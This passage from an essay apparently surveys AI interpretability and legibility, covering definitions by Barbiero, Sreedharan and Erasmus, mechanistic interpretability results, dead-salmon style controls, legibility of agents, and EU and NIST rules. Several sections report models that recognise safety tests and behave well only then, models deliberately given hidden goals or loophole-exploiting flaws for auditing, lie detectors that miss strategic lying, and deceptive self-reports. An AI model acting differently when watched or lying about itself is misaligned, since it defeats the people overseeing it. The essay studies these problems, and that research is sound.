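|---|---|---|---|---|
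| 0, 1 | 1 | Even | Not a one, red | It's a zero, so even |
| 0, 0 | 1 | Even | Not a one, not red | It's a zero, so even |
| 1, 0 | 0 | Not even | A one, not red | It's a one, so not even |

The two routes agree in every row. If we had swapped the translations, so that the first input meant "is red" and the second meant "is a one", the user would have read the first row as a one that isn't red and concluded that it was not even. The model's output would still have meant "even", so the translation would have failed.

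The definition has several advantages. It specifies the observer, and it allows for degrees, because the routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. It also excludes the astrologer, whose readings of the planets would not match what happens.

Checking it is much harder. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures made of only 100 black or white pixels, which is too many to check one by one. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a version in which the model and the user both go through a small set of concepts, such as "one" and "red", before reaching a result. The translations have to match at both the concepts and the result. One check then covers every picture with the same concepts.

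This version also helps with the network that tells cats from dogs. Under the basic definition, that network is almost completely interpretable to anyone who can tell them apart. If the network must also use concepts that the person shares, such as pointed ears, agreeing on the answer is no longer enough.

However, a model can pass the test even when its labels don't match their usual meanings. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin labels that turns on "unum" (one) for a zero and "nulla" (none) for a one. The model passes if we translate "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", but a user who relies on ordinary Latin would misread every picture. A correct translation therefore has to exist and be known to the user.

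The definition works less well when a vet can explain an illness she could not have predicted. Suppose she examines a lame ewe and finds that footrot bacteria got in through skin softened by wet ground. Her explanation is right, but the day before, she could not have said which of the 200 ewes in the field would go lame. If the input is the state of the flock the day before and the output is which ewe went lame, the two routes do not agree. Under the definition, the ewe is therefore barely interpretable to the vet, even though the vet can explain the illness very well.

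If we instead treat the infected foot as the input and the limp as the output, the vet meets the definition. But then we have chosen the input to fit the question she can answer, and the definition gives no rule for choosing inputs. Barbiero and colleagues argue that their definition also covers understanding the cause of a decision, because a user who matches a model on everything that directly affects its output has matched it on all the causes. This is plausible for a computer model with a complete list of inputs, but nobody has such a list for a ewe, and the vet can explain the limp without one.

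Barbiero and colleagues also say that their definition captures an earlier one, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. But nothing in their equation corresponds to "efficiently", so a method would count as interpretable whether the user needed a minute or a year to predict its results.

### One observer, three scores

In robotics, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) unifies the measures of legibility, predictability and explicability without claiming that they are the same. Explicability is how far a robot's behaviour fits what the observer expects. Earlier researchers had defined the three measures under incompatible assumptions. For example, they assumed that an observer judging legibility had several possible goals in mind, while an observer judging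 predictability had a single, correct theory of the robot.

Sreedharan and colleagues use a single observer who has several theories of what the robot is doing and also allows that it may be doing something unknown. She starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities as the robot moves.

In an example with invented numbers, an office robot is going to fetch coffee. Before the robot moves, a manager gives a probability of 0.45 to coffee, 0.45 to mail and 0.1 to something unknown. The robot's first few steps have a probability of 0.2 if it is fetching coffee, 0.05 if it is fetching mail and 0.02 if it is doing something unknown. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.002. After dividing each product by their total, the manager gives about 79% to coffee, 20% to mail and 2% to something unknown.

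All three scores come from these beliefs. Explicability is the total probability of the theories she had in mind, here about 98%. Legibility is the probability of the true goal, 79%. Predictability is the probability she gives to the route the robot actually takes from there, which could be low if there are many ways to the coffee.

Suppose the robot takes a strange detour after which it can no longer reach the mail. The detour has a probability of 0.002 if the robot wants coffee, 0 if it wants mail and 0.02 if it is doing something unknown. The manager then gives 31% to coffee and 69% to something unknown. Under the earlier definition of legibility, which left out the unknown option, the manager would have given coffee 100%, and the detour would have been perfectly legible.

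People seem to react as the new model predicts. In an online experiment, participants saw a map with coffee, mail and some clutter, and learned that the robot might have other tasks. When the robot took a roundabout route towards the coffee, 27 out of 30 people thought it wanted neither the coffee nor the mail. When it took a more natural route, 28 out of 31 correctly said it wanted the coffee.

In this model a movement can never be more legible than it is explicable, because the true goal is at most one of the theories that count towards explicability. Predictability is more independent. A robot that can't turn back may begin with a move that nobody can explain and then have only one way to continue, so the manager knows what it will do next but not why. A movement can also be explicable when she is wrong about its goal. A robot on its way to collect stationery might look exactly as if it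 were fetching coffee, and she would find nothing odd about it. So the three scores are different quantities even though they share an observer, just as the average and the spread of the same list of incomes are different quantities.

This approach is harder to extend to inner workings. Formally, we could replace the robot's movements with recordings of a network's activity, and the robot's possible goals with algorithms the network might be running. But researchers don't have a good list of possible algorithms for a large language model, so most of the probability would stay on "something unknown", which would be accurate but not very useful.

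Applying the model to networks also raises a problem of principle. The manager doesn't know the robot's goal because she has seen too little, and more evidence would help. Researchers who have all of a network's weights already have enough information to calculate everything it will do, but they can't see what follows from that information. The standard Bayesian observer wouldn't have this problem, because she draws every conclusion from her evidence at once. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that their model could allow for people's limited ability to calculate, but a version for networks would need a detailed account of which conclusions people miss, and that is most of what we want to know.

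### Interpretation as something done to an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues look for unity in explanations instead of predictions. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. One example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. We could explain why it put an image in a particular category by listing every pixel value and weight, working through each layer, and adding the rule that the network picks the most probable category. The list would be far too long for anyone to understand, but the conclusion would follow from it, and adding more steps would not stop it from being an explanation.

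On their account, we interpret an explanation like this by turning it into a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to remove minus signs, so it turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 unchanged. If we care only about positive numbers, we can replace the full explanation with "it returns its input". The new explanation covers fewer cases but is exactly right about them. Another kind of interpretation covers all the cases approximately, for example by describing a network with a small decision tree.

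This explains rather well why Lipton found so many methods, since they can all be ways of getting from a hard explanation to an easier one. But the account depends on what "more understandable" means, and Erasmus and colleagues don't try to give a full theory of understanding. They accept that one person may understand an explanation that another doesn't. Filan's comparison of the chess player with the minimax program suggests that an explanation can also be better for one purpose and worse for another. If so, the account doesn't settle whether interpretability is one concept, because it leaves open whether understanding is.

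Erasmus and colleagues also disagree with Barbiero and colleagues about who understands the sheep. Erasmus and colleagues hold that people can't understand something they can't explain, so a farmer who always knows which way a ewe will run, but couldn't say why, doesn't understand her behaviour. He does understand it by Barbiero and colleagues' matching test. The vet who can explain the footrot but couldn't predict it meets Erasmus and colleagues' requirement but fails the matching test. Both definitions are unified, but one treats explanation as the ability that matters and the other treats prediction that way.

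### Cheap, correct answers

A compromise would be to call a system legible to someone if they can get correct answers to their questions about it using few resources. Predicting a system means answering "What will it do?", and explaining it means answering "Why did it do that?" Someone who wants a proof is asking whether any input would make the system misbehave. This fits the complete definition, which includes an observer, a question, resources and a time, and it gives a reason that legibility matters in each case.

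The first difficulty is that some questions seem irrelevant to legibility. Anyone can easily find out how many weights a published network has, but this hardly makes the network more legible. We could limit the definition to questions about how the system works or behaves, but then that limit, rather than the rest of the definition, would determine much of what counts as legibility.

An answer can also be easy to get because someone else has worked it out. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so anyone can now look up whether the program about it will ever stop, but this doesn't make the program any easier to read. We might require people to work out the answer from the system itself, but this would exclude some of the tools that MacIver's relational view allows.

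Repairing fits least well, because engineers can sometimes remove a fault by retraining the network without being able to answer any question about the fault. If we count "What can I do to fix it?" as the question and "retrain it" as the answer, the answer would be much the same for almost every network.

Even if we dealt with these cases, the definition might give us only a shared form of words. The word "useful" expresses a single concept, that of helping someone achieve some purpose, but the person and the purpose vary from case to case. A fishing net and a tax adviser have little in common apart from being useful, and nobody expects a science to discover what usefulness is. "Legible" may likewise have one meaning even if legible systems share no property that explains why they are all legible.

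Legibility would have a more substantial core if learning to answer one kind of question made the others easier to answer. Sokol and Flach discuss a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light knows that pressing the switch turns it on. Someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the wire in the bulb. They can use the same knowledge to work out why the light has failed and what might fix it, and to answer questions about other circuits.

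Researchers could test this by training one group of people to predict an AI system's behavior, then checking whether that group learns to find the system's faults faster than an untrained group. The apartment experiments are a reason for low expectations, but they tested people who had just seen a model, and more practice might have given different results.

### The comparison with intelligence

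Psychologists had data on a similar question about intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, reasoning, memory and much else. A single score, usually called g, often accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a varied set of tests. Psychologists still disagree about what g is, but the correlations are a good reason to talk about general intelligence as well as separate abilities.

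Correlations don't prove that there is one underlying cause. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that they could also appear if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test used a lot of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important abilities and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, so their results will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

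A similar study of legibility would need many systems. Researchers would measure how well people could predict, explain, repair and prove things about each one. They would test each ability on a different group of similarly trained people, so that practice at one did not help with another. They would then check whether the systems that were easy to predict were also easy to explain, repair and prove things about.

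Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of written reasoning follows part of this design, but it covered only 12 models, too few to estimate correlations well, and all five of its measures had the same target, the chain of thought. Lipton, Barbiero and colleagues, and Erasmus and colleagues argue from definitions and examples, and do not draw on a fuller study, if one exists.

The result could depend on which systems the study included. If it included both tiny decision trees and networks with billions of weights, the trees would be easier in nearly every way, and the abilities would be strongly correlated. This might show only that small systems are easier to understand than large ones. A more informative study would compare systems of similar size that perform equally well on the same task. If the correlations disappeared, "legible" could still be one concept in the way that "useful" is. But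 an engineer who learned that a network was easy to predict would have no reason to expect it to be easy to repair.

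## What interpretability research should make legible, and to whom

A network that is easy to predict may still be hard to repair, so a researcher who wants to "make neural networks interpretable" has not yet chosen a goal. The phrase does not specify the observer, the target, the level of description, the ability or the resources. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into "human-understandable algorithms". This definition specifies the target and the level, but not which humans must understand the algorithms, how long they may take, or what they should be able to do afterwards.

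Four results from 2025 show how much interpretability research can vary in what it makes legible and to whom. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described what happens inside a language model when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found that the model's internal concept of Dallas activates a concept of Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. They call a group of connected concepts like this a circuit.

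Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports another Anthropic result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's safety tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers found a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

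*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found that the last layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, hold some information about where places are that was not in the model's initial representation of their names. Emmons and colleagues found that people should be able to follow the written reasoning of five models.

| Claim | Observer | Target | Level | Ability | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
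| Amodei: researchers can trace the steps from Dallas to Austin | Anthropic's researchers | Inner workings, for one question | Concepts and the links between them | Explain an answer; predicting new ones not stated | Access to the network, work by hand; time not stated |
| Anthropic, as Google DeepMind reports it: one pattern goes with recognising tests | Anthropic's researchers | Inner activity | A pattern across many neurons | Change behaviour | Access to the network, one pair of contrasting prompts |
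| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*: late layers hold locations | A small trained model; no person stated | Inner activity | Whole layers | Estimate latitude and longitude | Access to the network, a list of known locations |
| Emmons and colleagues: the reasoning is readable | The person who asked, with a language model standing in | Written reasoning | Ordinary text | Follow the text | No outside help |

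These are different achievements. The circuit explains one kind of answer. The pattern in Sonnet 4.5 let researchers change many answers, although Google DeepMind calls their understanding of what was happening "highly incomplete". Only the last claim concerns anyone outside a laboratory, but a language model did the grading. None of the four shows that a loan applicant or a regulator can now understand more about a network's inner workings than before.

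### Recovering the algorithm

The most ambitious aim is to work out the whole algorithm, or enough of it to find whatever is wrong. Amodei wants a check-up, like an MRI scan, that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards.

His best argument is that testing a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find out whether it deceives people, since a deceptive model would try to pass. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Sonnet 4.5 is a milder example of the problem, because its perfect score reflected its ability to spot tests. A full account of the model's algorithm would also cover inputs that nobody has tried, which is what Filan wanted from mechanistic transparency.

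The comparison with a scan also implies a particular observer and a particular ability. Patients don't usually read their own scans, so the observer is a specialist, probably employed by the developer, and the ability is diagnosis. The scan could succeed completely without the loan applicant learning anything from it.

Some evidence suggests that specialists can already diagnose faults, at least when they know a fault exists. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams, who knew there was a flaw, tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

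The main difficulty is the amount of work. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so this is probably 3% at most. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects there to be millions. At one circuit per person per day, a thousand researchers working 250 days a year would need four years to find a million, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times. Anthropic is therefore trying to automate the search, which would put its specialists in the same position as the farmer with the pain alarm.

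Still, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also admitted that someone could know all of a model's concepts and circuits without knowing how to make it safer.

Other researchers have become less hopeful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025), which Neel Nanda co-wrote, sets out the field's unsolved problems. By the end of that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. One reason was that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding combinations of neurons that stand for a concept, reproduce a network's activity only approximately, and the team saw no sign that the error would go away. Another was that networks often compensate when researchers disable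 a part, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the part was doing. The team still calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to abandon it.

### Explanations of networks with nothing to explain

A more basic worry is that interpretability methods may find things that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results using the standard methods of the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs.

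The mistake was to test many places without allowing for chance. If 1,000 places are unrelated to the photographs, and each has a 5% chance of looking related, about 50 will look related.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for nearly every popular way of explaining neural networks. In its own demonstration, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activity still correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a small model trained to predict something from a network's activity, also did better than guessing.

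Correcting for the number of tests would remove correlations like these, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. Random layers jumble the information in a sentence without destroying all of it, so a probe can presumably still detect a word such as "awful" even though the network has done nothing useful with it.

The recommended control is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. If k out of B copies do, the chance of a result this good from a network with nothing to find is estimated as

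p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 5%.

Every layer of the trained BERT was much better than guessing at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but none was clearly better than the 100 randomised copies used as a control. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were better than the copies.

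A weaker version of the claim about places held up. Before any layer of Pythia-160M had processed the names, a probe could account for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last few layers the difference was too consistent to be chance. So the network does compute some geographic information, but someone who compared the probe's results only with guessing would greatly overestimate how much.

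The results mean that the probe's success is no evidence that BERT computed whether a review is positive, because much of that information was in the words from the start. BERT's activity does contain the information, since the probe could extract it. Researchers with a different question can use a different control, such as randomising a single layer or comparing the network with a version from halfway through its training. Many of these controls take little computation, even for large models.

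Randomised copies don't help when several explanations fit the same trained network. In the study's very small example, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees no change in the output and concludes that A produces it. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Both explanations correctly predict the output for both inputs, and neither is simpler.

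A better experiment can settle this case. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces B to be 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only A. Forcing A to be 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only B. But a large network may have many backup routes that operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which experiments would reveal them. When explanations remain tied, the study recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the method happened to produce.

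It also argues that the correct explanation of a network depends on the explanation's purpose. Researchers have to say which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Once they have, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. This is close to filling in the five blanks, but it omits the observer, so an explanation could pass every control and still be too long for anyone to read. The study says that its framework is not meant for research on what people understand, though it recommends keeping human limits in mind.

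### Understanding enough for a task

Google DeepMind's alternative is to start with the ability. Its researchers choose a problem they expect to matter for very capable future systems, find a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. For Sonnet 4.5, the future problem is models that behave differently when someone is testing them, and the task was to stop a current model from doing so. Subtracting a pattern that came from one pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the work that had gone into them.

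The strongest reason for working this way is that researchers can find out they were wrong. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how closely they reproduced a network's activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what the improvement was good for. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built from readable concepts to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were better for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

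Researchers can also test understanding directly with a task, for example by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to discover it.

One danger is choosing the wrong task. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that works only if the model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on tests made up of such cases but miss a model that was lying strategically. Similarly, if researchers change a model's activity to stop it recognising tests, the model may behave worse because it no longer recognises the test or because the change has damaged it in some other way. Google DeepMind considers telling these apart a core difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even a useful-looking result can be spurious if nobody has compared it with a control.

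One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the whole approach, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Researchers who consider only projects likely to produce useful results within ten years might never start such work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that people can reduce the risks from AI a good deal without understanding intelligence from first principles. A third agreed about curiosity but pointed out that it had also driven the development of AI.

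Google DeepMind's team allows for curiosity by suggesting that researchers explore for a fixed period and then find a task to test what they have found. The team itself aims for two weeks but says the best length will vary from person to person. Darwin needed longer to discover natural selection, but most researchers won't make a discovery of that kind, and a fixed period would at least stop them from spending years on a measure that nobody knows how to interpret.

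### Networks that are easier to read

Researchers can also change the network instead of the tools for reading it. In 2025 OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero. A zero weight means no connection, so a reader has less to trace. If each neuron in an ordinary network takes inputs from 1,000 neurons in the previous layer, there are a million routes into it from two layers back. With only ten inputs per neuron, there are 100.

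Weight-sparse training produces legibility in James C. Scott's sense, since engineers change the network itself to make it easier to read, much as states reorganized villages to make them easier to record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats it as one of several ways to make networks interpretable by design. It is an attractive option for an engineer who wants to know how a small system works and can choose which system to use.

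The usual reply is that inherently interpretable models cost too much. Google DeepMind acknowledges some progress on them but sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. If they stay too expensive, researchers may end up understanding one network while companies sell another, and would then have to show that both work in the same way. Having few connections also doesn't guarantee that a network's parts mean anything to a person, as the network of 61 adjustable numbers shows.

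### New words, or an explanation from the model

Research can also teach the observer new concepts. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people can't understand AI systems with their existing vocabulary and need new words for the concepts the systems use. For example, Cammarata's cat-and-car neuron made sense only once he described it as a detector of V-shaped contours. If networks use many concepts that have no such description, people might have to learn them from examples, as vets learn to recognise foot diseases.

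A new word for a concept in a network is useless if nothing in the network matches it, and people may not notice the mismatch. For example, one combination of neurons had a clear name, "God", but only seemed to have that meaning. A sensible test would be whether people who have learned the word predict the network's behaviour on new cases better than people who haven't. People can also learn only so many words, which matters if a small model has a billion concepts.

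In the same year, Been Kim and other colleagues proposed having language models help people understand the models through conversation. This is probably the most promising aim for people who will never look at a circuit. A loan applicant could ask why the bank had refused her, say which part of the answer she didn't follow, and ask what would have happened if she had earned more. Unlike a diagram, a model in conversation can adjust its explanation to what each person knows.

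But an explanation that suits the listener may be false, like the coherent arguments that models gave for contradictory answers. Barez and colleagues include models that interpret themselves among six main research directions, and treat checking the models' reports as part of that work. One way to check is to train a model to have a known secret and see whether it reports the secret correctly. Self-reports are better suited to finding ordinary mistakes than deception, because a model trying to deceive people could also lie about itself. Detecting deception, the problem that most worries Amodei, would still require someone to examine the model's internals.

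### Are mechanisms the right target?

All this assumes that understanding a network's mechanisms, when possible, is worth the effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They say that years of work on mechanisms have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and blame a flawed foundational assumption in the field.

The doubt is easiest to defend if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a network's skills can't be greatly compressed. A coarser description might then be more useful than an account of the network's mechanisms. For example, the pattern in Sonnet 4.5 helped researchers even though they didn't know in any detail how the network produced or used it.

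Interpretability research seems to have given some insight. Google DeepMind, which was disappointed with its progress, still credits the field with discovering that models plan ahead in ways they don't write down, and with helping to explain some worrying behaviour. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the number of success stories is rising fast, even though researchers have grown used to reactions from scepticism to dismissal.

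The two sides may be talking about different kinds of explanation. The argument from compression is a strong objection to explaining everything a large model does, but a much weaker one to explaining a single behaviour, such as how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, because that explanation may be short even if the whole network has no short description. Someone deciding whether to fund research on mechanisms would want to know which kind of explanation the researchers were trying to produce.

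### Four readers of one AI agent

In most of these aims, the observers are researchers. Recommendations for companies and governments often include many more observers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them AI companies, government institutes and universities. A companion report includes legibility in its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments.

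The report asks for ways to represent an agent's decision-making, including its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms that deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders can understand. It calls an agent auditable if someone can reconstruct what it did, and legible if they can understand it. This use of "legible" is clearer than most because it specifies what should be understood and by whom, but the report says little about what each of the four groups should be able to do with an explanation.

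Suppose a bank uses an agent to read loan applicants' documents and refuse anyone who earns less than £20,000 a year. An applicant sends a payslip for £600 a week. The agent mistakes this for a month's pay, records her income as £7,200 a year instead of £31,200, and refuses the loan.

The bank, as the deployer, needs to know how many other people with weekly pay it has refused. The technicians who operate the agent need to know which tool read the payslip and what it returned. The loan officer who uses the agent needs a warning about the doubtful figure before the letter goes out. The applicant needs to know what income the bank recorded and how to correct it.

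One account is unlikely to serve all four. A full log would help the technicians, but the applicant probably couldn't find the mistake in it. A sentence about her recorded income would be enough for her, but the bank would learn nothing from it about the other cases. All four could share a record of what the agent did, and the bank could use it to produce a different account for each. Accounts based on the same record should at least agree with one another.

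The companion report describes one proposal for what such a record should contain, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines summaries of the agent's plans with the inputs and outputs of its tools and an indicator of whether it followed the rules. In the payslip case, the summary would look fine, because checking income and applying the minimum was the right plan. The agent would also seem to have followed the bank's rule. Only the tool's output would show the mistake. A technician who read the whole packet could find it, but a loan officer who read only the summary and the indicator might be reassured.

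The report also recommends alerting users to consequential decisions as they happen, with the deployer choosing which ones. These alerts use up users' attention, which explanations often take for granted. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned that people who see many requests for approval start approving them without looking. The loan officer may understand a warning on Monday morning but overlook the same warning on Friday, when it is the two-hundredth of the week.

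### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act treats two of these observers separately. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make the systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives certain people affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in it and "the main elements of the decision taken".

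Neither article requires anyone to recover a network's algorithm. The bank could satisfy much of Article 13 with good instructions from the agent's maker about what the agent's output means and when it is likely to be wrong. Article 86 would presumably require the bank to tell the applicant that the agent took her income from the payslip and that the bank refused her for earning too little. Whether the bank must also give the figure of £7,200 matters to her, because only the figure would show her the mistake.

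These duties also take effect later than many people expected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13, so the delay may not formally cover it. But the right applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it may be hard to use before the rules for classing them take effect.

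The American standards agency NIST instead divides the subject by what is to be understood. In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability refers to the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose. For the bank's agent, explainability would cover an account of how it turned a payslip into £7,200 a year. Interpretability would include knowing that "refused" means the recorded income was below the minimum, not that the agent suspected fraud.

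Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the same two words in almost the opposite way. For them, explainability is about understanding a system's outputs, and interpretability is about understanding its internal workings. A supplier who promised the bank an "interpretable" agent could therefore meet NIST's definition by providing a good guide to the agent's output. A researcher who followed Kowalska and Kwaśnicka would object that the bank had learned nothing about how the agent worked.
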